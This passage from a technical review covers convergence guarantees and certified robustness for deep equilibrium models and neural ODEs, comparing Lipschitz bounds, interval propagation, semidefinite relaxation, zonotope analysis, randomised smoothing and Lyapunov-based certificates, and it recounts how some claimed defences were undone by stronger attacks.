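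The evidence that SheafDEQ converges therefore comes from its experiments, which are encouraging but small. Bourgerie and colleagues ran a trained network for 100 iterations from six kinds of positive starting state, and the residual kept falling. A version without the normalisation had larger residuals but was just as accurate over those 100 iterations, so a classifier's answers can be stable while its state is still changing. The normalised version did better when nodes used out-of-date information from their neighbours. In one such test, its outputs differed from those of the ordinary run by 0.07%, compared with 4% for the unnormalised version.

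Normalisation did not make the network more accurate. In the main test, the network had to sort the 1,500 nodes of a graph into three communities after some links were randomly rewired. With half the links rewired, the median accuracy over five training runs was 91.6% with normalisation and 98.3% without. Accuracy in the normalised runs ranged from 51.3% to 99.4%, so training was much less dependable than one might expect from the theorem.

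### How much accuracy a guarantee costs

Networks with guaranteed convergence lose some accuracy because the bounds used to constrain them are loose, and tighter bounds can recover that accuracy. Spectral normalisation, a common way to limit a network's Lipschitz constant, caps each layer's constant separately and multiplies the caps to bound the whole network's. The product is usually much larger than the true constant, because the inputs that one layer stretches most are rarely the ones the next layer stretches most. The designer must then restrict the network far more than the guarantee requires.

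*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) compares two ways of building bi-Lipschitz networks, which have both a lower and an upper limit on how much they change distances. The lower limit prevents inputs that are far apart from producing nearly identical outputs. Wang and colleagues bound several layers jointly, using conditions closely related to those of Revay and colleagues, and test their networks against spectrally normalised ones that must satisfy the same limits. On CIFAR-10, the jointly bounded networks reached 86.2% accuracy under the loosest limits, against 76.7% for the spectrally normalised ones. Under the tightest limits, the figures were 84.5% and 62.7%.

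These networks compute their output in a single ordinary pass and need a fixed point only when run backwards to recover the input from the output. Wang and colleagues prove that this fixed point is unique and find it with a three-operator splitting method. The method converges if its step size is below 1/(τ − 1), where τ is the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one. Giving the network more freedom raises τ, so guaranteed convergence requires smaller steps.

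There is a similar trade-off in medical imaging. Pramanik and Jacob (2021), in *Improved Model Based Deep Learning Using Monotone Operator Learning (MOL)*, reconstruct brain scans from incomplete measurements by alternating a learned correction with a step that restores agreement with the scanner's data. This iteration provably converges if the learned part has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Without any constraint, it diverged during training. Spectral normalisation prevented the divergence, but the images scored 38.31 decibels on a standard measure of quality (higher is better), compared with 41.02 for a conventional network with ten fixed steps and no constraint.

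Pramanik and Jacob then replaced the hard cap with a penalty. At each reconstructed training image, they searched for the small disturbance that the learned part amplified most, and added that amplification to the training loss. The score rose to 40.75, almost as good as the unconstrained network's, with about a tenth of the memory. The penalty does not guarantee convergence, although they describe the result as having that guarantee. The theorem requires a constant below 1 everywhere, and the penalty only makes this more likely, because the search can miss the worst disturbance and the penalty covers only the neighbourhoods of training images.

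### Encouraging convergence during training

The best-known penalty of this kind is Jacobian regularisation. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) introduced it in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* because DEQs become harder to solve as they train. By the end of training, a DEQ can need more than three times as many iterations as at the start, and this happens to monotone networks as well. Small design changes can also make training fail. When Bai and colleagues moved a normalisation step inside the layer of a DEQ language model, training diverged after about 25,000 steps.

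Bai and colleagues penalize the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J at the fixed point, divided by the number of coordinates in the state. The square root of that sum, the Frobenius norm, is never smaller than the spectral radius, so reducing it tends to make the fixed point attract more strongly. Calculating all of J would take far too much computation, so they estimate the sum by multiplying J by one random vector and squaring the length of the result, which is correct on average.

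The table shows their results, with the number of layer evaluations in brackets. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Task | Parameters | No penalty | No penalty, stopped early | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 10 million | 93.6% (17) | 89.1% (6) | 93.1% (6) |
| ImageNet, accuracy | about 62 million | 77.5% (30) | – | 76.8% (15) |
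| WikiText-103, perplexity | 98 million | 24.0 (30) | 29.2 (12) | 24.9 (12) |

The penalty cut computation by roughly half or more and slightly reduced accuracy. It also stabilized the language model that had diverged, which then reached a perplexity of 24.5. These networks are between ten and a hundred times the size of Winston and Kolter's million-parameter network, and they use transformer and multi-scale image layers that the monotone formula does not cover. Bai and colleagues argue that designs with built-in proofs depend too much on special layers to scale well. Their own results show that giving up the proof lets a designer use larger networks and more kinds of layers.

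The penalty doesn't guarantee convergence, however. Training minimises it together with the prediction error, so the network can end up with a larger Jacobian wherever that improves its predictions. Doubling the penalty's weight from 0.6 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 92.7%, so designers can't simply keep raising it until the instability disappears. A small penalty value also doesn't imply a small spectral radius. With a state of 110,000 numbers, a value of 0.01 still allows a Frobenius norm of 33. Bai and colleagues therefore estimated the spectral radius separately for the language model and found that the penalty did keep it under control, but they tracked an average over validation data, which can be small even when some inputs have a fixed point that repels. They acknowledge that the method "only empirically alleviates" the growing instability. For an input unlike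 the training data, users still have to run the solver and check the residual.

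## Certificates that bound the output under small input changes

A monotone network has a limit on how far its fixed point can move when the input changes. People who rely on a classifier care more about the predicted class, which can stay the same as the fixed point moves and then suddenly switch. For a particular input, a certificate uses this limit to give a certified radius. The predicted class provably stays the same under any input change within that radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

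### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, from the input to the list of scores, with changes in both measured by Euclidean length. If the input changes by a distance r, the list of scores changes by a vector e of length at most Lr.

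The gap between two classes shrinks fastest when all of e falls on their two scores, lowering one and raising the other equally. Each score then moves by ‖e‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2‖e‖, which is at most √2Lr. The prediction cannot change while this is below the margin, so

certified radius = margin / (√2 L)

A margin of 2 and L = 10 give a radius of 2/14.14, or about 0.14. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows one pixel to change by 0.14, or every pixel of a 28 × 28 image to change by 0.005.

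Many attacks limit the change in each pixel separately, so distance is measured in the maximum norm, the largest change in any single number. Two scores can then each move by the full Lr in opposite directions, so the radius becomes margin/(2L), with L also measured in the maximum norm.

The certificate does not cover larger changes, although many of them leave the meaning of an image intact. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along its edges by almost 1. If a change within the radius does alter what the image shows, the network's prediction will not change, so it will be wrong for the new image. The original prediction may also be wrong. A network that outputs "cat" for every input has an infinite radius at each one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that a network both classifies correctly and certifies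 at a given radius. For a new input with no label, the radius does not show the user whether the prediction is correct.

### The bound for monotone networks

*Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter) bounds the Lipschitz constant L using the monotonicity parameter m. In a monotone layer z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), the fixed point moves by at most ‖U‖/m times the change in the input. If the output layer multiplies the state by a matrix G, then L for the scores is at most ‖G‖‖U‖/m.

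This bound requires the slope condition on σ, the monotone condition on W, Euclidean distance, and two exact fixed points. A real solver stops early, so its fixed points are never quite exact. If the final step changes the state by a vector r, the new state is the exact fixed point of the same network with its bias shifted by −Wr, so it lies within ‖Wr‖/m of the true fixed point. To account for this error, a user can subtract its largest possible effect on the scores from the margin.

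A small network in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) shows how tight the bound can be. Its W has rows (−4, −1) and (1, −4), its U has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), b is zero and σ is ReLU. It predicts class 1 when z₁ exceeds z₂. For the input (0.2, 0.5), the fixed point is (0.123, 0.085), so the margin z₁ − z₂ is 0.0385. Since m can be as large as 5 and ‖U‖ is √2, L is 0.283. The certified radius is then 0.096, while the true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction is 0.098.

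If each of the two input numbers can change by up to 0.05, the possible inputs form a square whose corners are 0.071 from the original input, so the certificate still covers the whole square. For an input with n numbers, the largest maximum-norm region that fits inside a Euclidean one has a radius smaller by a factor of √n. This factor is 1.4 here, but 28 for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels.

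Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, measured this loss on a monotone MNIST network with a state of 87 numbers. The ‖U‖/m bound gave a Lipschitz constant of 4.80 in Euclidean distance but about 824 in the maximum norm. Of 100 test images, it certified 91 at a Euclidean radius of 0.1 and none at a maximum-norm radius of 0.01. (They required the margin to exceed 2Lr in both cases. In Euclidean distance √2Lr is enough, so 91 may be an underestimate.)

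A designer can also make L small during training. Havens, Araujo and colleagues did this in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, using the Lipschitz-bounded design of Revay and colleagues with the bound set to 1. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, their network certified 36.1% of test images at the standard benchmark Euclidean radius of 36/255 (0.141), compared with 55.5% for an ordinary layered network with L = 1.

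Havens and colleagues then rewrote the layered network as an equilibrium network. If the state lists the outputs of all the layers at once, W only has to pass outputs from earlier layers to later ones, and the fixed point consists of the outputs that a single ordinary pass would compute. The rewritten network keeps the same Lipschitz bound. After 40 more epochs of training with W free to change, certified accuracy rose to 56.2%. Most of this robustness came from the ordinary network, and the equilibrium form added less than a percentage point. They acknowledge that the largest ordinary Lipschitz networks do better.

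### Upper and lower limits for every number

A Lipschitz constant has to cover every input the network could receive, whereas interval bound propagation examines only the region around one input. It replaces each value passing through the network with a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the upper limits of values with positive weights and the lower limits of values with negative weights. The lower limit is calculated the opposite way.

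In an equilibrium network, the bounds on the state depend on themselves. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, showed that these bounds can be found as the fixed point of a second equilibrium equation. They designed a layer, IBP-MonDEQ, whose weights ensure that this fixed point exists and is unique.

The second equation can fail to converge even when the original network converges. *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) found that its step contracts only if |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values, has a norm below 1. For example, if W has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), its norm is 0.85 and the network converges, but the norm of |W| is 1.2 because positive and negative weights no longer cancel.

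Interval limits are also loose when they converge. For the two-number network and the square of inputs around (0.2, 0.5), interval limits on the forward-backward solver with α = 0.1 put z₁ between 0.098 and 0.148 and z₂ between 0.060 and 0.110. These ranges overlap, so the certificate fails, although the class is the same throughout the square. The limits allow z₁ to be at its lowest while z₂ is at its highest, even though the first needs a low x₂ and the second needs a high one.

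Training can compensate for much of this looseness. Li and colleagues computed the limits for every training example and trained their network, CerDEQ, to classify correctly even in the worst case the limits allowed. They also kept W close to a scaled orthogonal matrix, because shrinking W enough to make the limits converge weakened the network. On CIFAR-10, at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, CerDEQ reached a certified accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 33.1% for IBP-MonDEQ.

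This kind of training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. In a shorter run of 70 passes, CerDEQ classified only 46.6% of unaltered images correctly and certified 32.8%. A seven-layer convolutional network with the same number of parameters classified 43.4% correctly and certified 31.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to depth. They argue that an equilibrium layer can be expressive without stacking many layers, each of which widens the interval limits in an ordinary network. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, CerDEQ certified 5.55%.

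### Solving for the worst case

Chen, Magron and colleagues avoid repeated steps altogether by treating the fixed-point equation as a set of constraints. For ReLU, y = max(0, x) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0

Writing every coordinate of z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b) this way turns the whole network into a list of linear and quadratic conditions. For each other class, one can then maximize that class's score minus the predicted class's score over all permitted inputs and the states that satisfy the conditions. If the maximum is negative for every other class, the prediction is certified. The monotone condition ensures that each input has exactly one such state and that a suitable solver will find it.

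Computing the exact maximum is intractable in general, so Chen, Magron and colleagues relax the problem. They replace each product of two unknowns, such as z₁z₂, with a new unknown, and require only that the matrix of these new unknowns be positive semidefinite. The matrix built from any actual state meets this requirement, but so do some matrices that correspond to no state. The relaxed maximum can therefore be higher than the exact one, but never lower. If it is negative, the certificate is valid, and if it is positive, the image may still be safe.

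An equilibrium network suits this method because it has only one layer of unknowns. For MNIST, the matrix has 872 rows. Each image still took about 1,350 seconds, since the method checks up to nine other classes at around 150 seconds each. It certified 99 of 100 images at a Euclidean radius of 0.1. In the maximum norm, it certified 99 at a radius of 0.01, 24 at 0.05 and none at 0.1.

Two other versions need less computation. One encloses all the possible score lists in an ellipsoid. It took 500 seconds per image and certified 92 images at 0.01 but none at 0.05. The other uses a similar relaxation to compute a single Lipschitz constant for all images, which took about half an hour in total. It reduced the maximum-norm constant from about 824 to about 110, enough to certify 24 images at 0.01.

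Chen, Magron and colleagues conclude that monotone networks are much more robust to Euclidean changes than to maximum-norm ones. But they use the same radius for both norms, and a change to an MNIST image that measures 0.1 in the maximum norm can measure 2.8 in the Euclidean norm. Some of the difference in robustness therefore comes from how the two norms measure size.

### Running the solver on a whole set of inputs

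Müller and colleagues' tool, Craft, applies each solver step to a set of states instead of a single state. It represents the set as a zonotope, a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by any coefficient between −1 and 1. Different numbers in the state can share a coefficient, so the zonotope preserves information about which numbers rise and fall together, which interval limits lose.

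Craft starts from the fixed point of the original input and applies the solver step for all permitted inputs at once, which produces a set of states. After each step, it checks whether the new set lies inside the old one. Once it does, further exact steps cannot leave the set. If the solver also converges to the fixed point for each permitted input, the set contains all of those fixed points. Craft then takes more steps to shrink the set without losing any fixed points, and finally checks the output scores.

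This differs from the usual analysis of a program with a loop, which keeps every state the program might pass through. A user of an equilibrium network needs only the final states. In the two-number example, the usual analysis produced a set whose scores included both classes, while Craft certified the whole square.

The bounds are still somewhat loose. ReLU bends the set into a shape that is no longer a zonotope, so Craft has to cover it with a slightly larger one. Craft also merges directions to keep their number from growing, and each merge enlarges the set again. Checking exactly whether one zonotope contains another is intractable, so Müller and colleagues use a restricted shape and a faster check that never wrongly reports containment but sometimes misses it.

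Their experiments also show why the solver's convergence proof matters. For the 87-number MNIST network, forward-backward splitting provably converges only when its step size α is below 0.0125. Using only this solver, Craft found no containment in that range. At larger values it appeared to certify 26 of 100 images, but the theorem behind the certificates did not apply. Müller and colleagues therefore find the first set with Peaceman-Rachford splitting, which converges for every positive α, and then tighten it with forward-backward splitting. This combination certified 30 images at a maximum-norm radius of 0.05, while simple interval limits certified none.

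On the same network and at the same radius, the semidefinite method certified 24 images and took 600 seconds per image, while Craft took 16 seconds. An attack failed on 75 images, 45 of which had no certificate. The gap between the number of images that withstood the attack and the number certified was much smaller for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, Craft certified 29 of the 32 images that withstood the attack.

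Craft can also cover input regions much larger than the area around one test image. Müller and colleagues trained a monotone network to recommend one of five manoeuvres to an aircraft, based on a nearby aircraft's position and heading. By splitting the input space into many small regions, they certified a constant recommendation over 82.8% of the relevant space. Most of the gaps lay along the boundaries between recommendations, where no certificate is possible. They also found a small, unexpected pocket inside an area where the network otherwise certifiably recommends a strong right turn, which an engineer would want to inspect.

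### Smoothing by random noise

Randomised smoothing works for any classifier. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, but the original network may still be sensitive to small input changes.

Suppose the network assigns class A to a share p of all possible noisy copies. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of copies, and the share may fall. In the worst case, it falls to

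Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Class A keeps a majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 0.64.

This argument does not depend on how the network computes its answer. It holds even if the network has several fixed points or none, or if its solver stops after a single step. In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested a multiscale DEQ for images, trained with noise and a Jacobian penalty. They certified 19% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.25 with one solver step per noisy copy, and 55% with 30 steps. The one-step certificates are just as valid, but the network is right less often. Under the same conditions, they certified 54% with ResNet-110, an ordinary network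 with no fixed point to find. The success of smoothing on DEQs therefore does not show that fixed points make a network robust.

These certificates can be wrong because nobody can compute p exactly. Gao and colleagues estimated a lower limit for p from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. Even if the network gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the lower limit is only about 0.9993, so with σ = 0.5 no image can have a certified radius above about 1.6, however robust the network is.

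Solving for 10,000 fixed points took 12.9 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image and 88 seconds for one ImageNet image. Gao and colleagues' method, serialized random smoothing, uses convergence only to speed this up, by starting each solve from the final state of the previous one. The noisy copies of an image resemble each other, so their fixed points tend to be close together and a few steps are usually enough.

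Reusing states makes the statistics invalid, because each answer may now depend on the one before. If the solver never moved, all 10,000 answers would copy the first. Gao and colleagues correct for this by solving a small random sample of the copies again from the standard starting state. They use the disagreements to estimate an upper limit on the share of votes for class A that were due to the reused state, and discard that share. If 9,500 copies vote for A and the upper limit is 2%, the method counts 9,310 votes, and for σ = 0.5 the radius falls from about 0.79 to 0.71. The 0.1% chance of error covers both estimates together.

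### Certified accuracy across methods

The guarantees from smoothing each hold with a probability of at least 99.9%. All other guarantees in the table are deterministic, meaning that they involve no sampling, but the proofs still assume exact fixed points and exact arithmetic. A dash means that the source gives no certification time.

| Method | Data | Distance and radius | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
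|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound of 1, Havens and colleagues | MNIST | Euclidean, 1 | 73.1% | – |
| Lipschitz bound of 1, Havens and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 | 56.2% | – |
| Intervals, Wei and Kolter | CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 33.1% | – |
| Intervals, Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 35.3% | – |
| Semidefinite, Chen, Magron and colleagues | MNIST, 87-number state | Maximum, 0.05 | 24% | 1,350 |
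| Craft, Müller and colleagues | MNIST, 87-number state | Maximum, 0.05 | 30% | 16 |
| Craft, Müller and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | Maximum, 0.05 | 68% | 22 |
| Craft, Müller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional | Maximum, 2/255 | 29% | 41 |
| Smoothing, 30 steps, Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 45% | 12.9 |
| Smoothing, reused states, 3 steps, Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 45% | 2.6 |
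| Smoothing, 14 steps, Gao and colleagues | ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | 33% | 88 |
| Smoothing, reused states, 3 steps, Gao and colleagues | ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | 33% | 27 |

Measuring distance differently can reverse the ranking of these methods. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by up to 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of at most 0.43. Smoothing certified 45% of images at 0.5, which covers every such change, while Craft certified 29% (on a much smaller network). Changing each number by up to 8/255 can give a length of 1.74, which exceeds the limit of 1.6 for smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, but interval training still certifies about a third of the images.

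Comparisons with ordinary networks are less reliable than their reported precision suggests. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found in *CTBench* that researchers often evaluate certified training methods with different schedules and poorly tuned settings. When they tuned the methods systematically under the same conditions, almost all improved on their published results. CerDEQ's 1.6-point lead over a convolutional network is small enough that better tuning of the convolutional network might remove it.

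*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) redesigns each operation in a multiscale DEQ to limit the step's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state. Its analysis leaves out input processing, which does not affect whether the iteration converges. The redesign therefore controls κ in the bound L/(1 − κ), but not L. A robustness certificate would also need a limit on L, which measures how strongly the input affects the step, and another on the sensitivity of the layer that turns the final state into scores.

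## Stability of neural ODEs and the robustness claimed for it

A basic neural ODE uses its input only to set the starting state of the differential equation dz/dt = g(z). A small change to the input therefore matters only if the original and changed starting states lead to different end states. Several groups have tried to make neural ODEs robust by controlling where these states end up, using concepts from control theory.

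An equilibrium of the equation is a state where g(z) = 0. It is Lyapunov stable if paths stay as close to it as we like, for all time, provided they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and nearby paths converge to it. For example, the hanging rest state of a frictionless pendulum is only Lyapunov stable, because a small push makes the pendulum swing gently forever. Friction makes that state asymptotically stable by bringing the pendulum back to rest. A set of states is forward invariant if no path that enters it ever leaves.

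The usual way to prove stability without solving the equation is to find a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a path. Take the equation

dz/dt = z − z³

which has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. For the equilibrium at 1, let V = (z − 1)². The chain rule gives

dV/dt = 2(z − 1)(z − z³) = −2z(z + 1)V

For positive z, this is negative everywhere except at 1, so every positive starting state converges to 1. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the factor 2z(z + 1) is at least 1.5, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−1.5t). That interval is forward invariant, because a path could leave it only if V rose above 0.25. By symmetry, every negative starting state converges to −1, and 0 is a repelling fixed point.

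Suppose a classifier takes its answer from the sign of z. Its decision boundary is then the boundary between the two basins, at 0. If a disturbance moves the starting value from 0.3 to 0.2, the equation removes the difference, but if it moves the value from 0.01 to −0.01, the equation magnifies the difference until the solutions approach 1 and −1. An equilibrium model uses the input at every step, so a change to the input persists and usually shifts the fixed point.

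Proving that 1 and −1 are stable therefore does not show how far a particular input starts from the boundary. The proof also does not cover the conventional network that most neural ODE classifiers use to turn the image into z(0). That network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in z(0).

### A stable design that only resisted one attack

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE to be stable, got excellent results, and then worked out why the results were misleading. Their state has two parts, p and q, which drive each other:

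dq/dt = σ(Wp − γq), dp/dt = σ(−Wᵀq − γp)

Here σ is a strictly increasing activation function and γ is a small positive damping constant. Without the damping and activation, the equation only rotates the state, which preserves its length. They prove that for any distance δ there is some ε such that starting states within ε of each other give outputs within δ of each other, however long the equation runs.

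The theorem gives no value for ε, so it can't certify robustness to any particular change to an image. The experiments also set γ to zero, although the theorem assumes that it is positive. This difference matters over long times because, with γ = 0 and tanh as the activation, a state of two numbers travels round a closed loop. Larger loops take longer, so two states that start on neighbouring loops gradually fall out of step until they are on opposite sides.

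Huang, Yu and colleagues trained two versions on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. SONet uses the stable design throughout, while SOBlock uses it only for the first layer of a ten-layer residual network. For comparison, they trained a residual network with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 0.031, about 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images each network still classified correctly.

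| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| SOBlock | 91.6 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 0 | 11.7 |
| TRADES | 76.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 66.0 |

Against PGD, SOBlock beat adversarial training by a wide margin without losing ordinary accuracy, but the CW attack fooled it on every image. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, works on the gap between class scores instead of the usual training loss. SPSA uses no gradients and instead tries small random changes, keeping track of which ones help. It has less information than PGD and should do worse, as it does against TRADES, but it did far better than PGD against both stable networks.

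They then varied the solver, using a larger base network. When they trained and ran SOBlock with either of two fixed-step solvers, 20 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. With Dopri5, a popular adaptive-step solver, accuracy under the same attack was 71.2% at a tolerance of 0.1 and 63.9% at 0.001. An ordinary neural ODE without the stable design also fell to 0% with fixed steps, but scored 42.7% with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1. The apparent robustness depended on the solver, and the network's proven stability did not protect it when the steps were fixed.

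Dopri5 computes two estimates of the next state, one more accurate than the other, and uses their difference to choose the step length, so the steps change as the attacker changes the image. At a tolerance of 0.1, the solver's first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 PGD iterations, while at 0.001 it shrank only from 0.097 to 0.094. Huang, Yu and colleagues argue that these shifts disturb the gradients PGD relies on. This is probably not the whole explanation, because CW also follows gradients through the solver and it succeeded completely. CW's success also shows that harmful inputs existed that PGD did not find.

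### SODEF and its re-evaluation

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to place each image's features close to an asymptotically stable equilibrium, so that the equation would pull a slightly displaced start back. In their design, SODEF, a conventional network computes the features z(0), a neural ODE layer runs from there to time T, and a final layer assigns the class. Training adds three penalties to the classification loss, all calculated at z(0):

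- The first reduces the size of g, so that the state starts almost at rest.
- The second makes the diagonal entries of the Jacobian J of g negative.
- The third makes each diagonal entry larger in size than the rest of its row combined.

If the second and third conditions hold in every row, all eigenvalues of J have negative real parts. At an equilibrium, this is the continuous-time counterpart of a spectral radius below 1. The method also fixes the final layer so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible.

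Kang and colleagues proved that the feature vectors cannot all be stable equilibria if they fill a region of space. If they were all equilibria, g would be zero throughout the region, so J would be zero too, and nothing would pull a displaced state back. They then proved a weaker result under some assumptions, including that the features of different classes do not overlap. For any ε, some g has an average size below ε, meets the two Jacobian conditions on average, and has at least one stable equilibrium among the features of each class. The theorem does not show that training finds such a g. Because the size bound and the Jacobian conditions hold only on average, they may also fail for individual images.

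The experiments appeared to show a large gain in robustness. Kang and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard combination of three gradient-based attacks and one, called Square, that needs only the network's outputs. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean length, SODEF kept 79.1% accuracy without adversarial training, compared with 0% for the network without the ODE layer.

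Their own results contained warning signs, though. On a TRADES network for CIFAR-10, the strongest gradient attack left 53.7% accuracy and Square left 59.1%, which is normal because Square sees only the network's outputs. With SODEF attached, Square became the stronger attack, leaving 62.2% accuracy while the strongest gradient attack left 64.2%. In another CIFAR-10 test, PGD aimed directly at SODEF left 55.6%, but images made to fool a plain ResNet-18 left only 34%. An attacker with full access to a network should not do better by attacking a different one. Kang and colleagues suggested obfuscated gradients as a possible reason.

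Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* by testing a version of SODEF built on a much stronger adversarially trained network. This version had kept 71.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They attacked the underlying network by itself and gave the resulting images to the full system, which lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, the figure the public leaderboard RobustBench now uses to rank it. The underlying network alone scored 66.56%, so adding SODEF had made it slightly less robust. None of the defences they examined, all of which do extra computation on each test image, improved significantly on an ordinary fixed network.

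### Using the classification loss as a Lyapunov function

A state can converge reliably to an equilibrium that belongs to the wrong class. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, dealt with this by making the classification loss itself the Lyapunov function. For an image with label y, V is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. They want every state z to satisfy

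dV/dt ≤ −κV

where κ is a chosen positive rate. One version of their training samples random states and times and penalises any violation of this condition, so it doesn't have to solve the equation during training.

LyaNet's state starts at zero for every image, and the image enters through g. This makes LyaNet more like an equilibrium model, because an attacker's change to the image acts throughout the run and can't be absorbed by a basin of attraction as a change to the starting state could be.

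If the violations are exactly zero for a training example, its loss at time t is at most e^(−κt) times its starting loss. A network that starts undecided between ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. With κ = 2, the loss at time 1 is then at most 0.31, which gives the right class a probability of at least 73%. Their robustness theorem covers any change of at most ε per pixel, and guarantees the right class as long as

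δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)) ≤ ln 2

Here δ is the final loss on the unaltered image and L is a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. A loss below ln 2 means the right class has more than half of the probability. With κ = 2 and δ = 0.31, the guarantee covers changes of 8/255 only if L is at most about 28. LyaNet's training does not limit L. Real training also leaves some violations, a case Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues left for future work.

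The LyaNet paper reports robustness only against PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LyaNet kept 41.0% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for the same network with ordinary training. With a Euclidean limit of 127/255, the improvement was less than a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, LyaNet gained 1.7 points at 8/255 but did slightly worse than ordinary training at the Euclidean limit. Given the experience with SONet and SODEF, a gain against PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness.

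### Certifying forward invariance

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, obtained a robustness certificate by weakening the requirement on the state. It no longer has to converge to the right answer, only to stay in the region where the right class has the highest score.

In their classifier, the state is a list of class probabilities that all start equal, and the image again enters through g. For class y they define

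V = 1 − (z_y − largest other entry)

so V is below 1 exactly when y is in the lead. If V is decreasing at every point of the boundary V = 1, no path can cross out of the region, however long it runs. To cover every change of the input up to a length ε, they require

dV/dt ≤ −ε L_V L_g

on the boundary, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V and L_g is that of g with respect to the image. L_V is √2, and they build g from orthogonal layers, which keep L_g at 1. For the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141, V must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary.

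The boundary has infinitely many points, so the method checks a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to bound how much dV/dt can change between grid points. If the condition holds by a large enough margin at every grid point, it holds on the whole boundary. This check does not require solving the differential equation. It also does not rely on attacks failing to find a harmful input, so obfuscated gradients cannot inflate the result.

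Their network certified 42.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at this radius, with 78.3% accuracy on unaltered images. The table shows the results when they left out parts of the method.

| Training | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Lyapunov training | 69.1% | 56.9% | 16.8% |
| LyaNet with a limited Lipschitz constant | 73.2% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| LyaNet with sampling focused on the leading region | 82.8% | 74.8% | 0% |
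| Full FI-ODE | 78.3% | 67.5% | 42.3% |

The network without a limited Lipschitz constant was the most accurate under attack, but none of its predictions could be certified. Most of the certified accuracy comes from the Lipschitz limit, and the new sampling adds less than a percentage point. Layered and equilibrium networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 reach a higher certified accuracy, about 56% at the same radius, so forward invariance is not yet the best way to certify a photo classifier.

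Certifying neural ODEs looks more promising for controlling machines, which was the main purpose of FI-ODE. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues trained a small network to balance a simulated segway. They certified that if the segway starts inside a set of safe states, it stays there, even if each physical parameter differs by up to 2% from its assumed value. In tests on 1,000 starting states and parameter values chosen to be as difficult as possible, the segway stayed in the safe set every time, compared with 92.8% of the time under a standard robust linear controller. The state consists of measurable quantities, such as the segway's angle and speed, so an engineer can check whether the segway starts in the certified set.

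### Matching basins to classes

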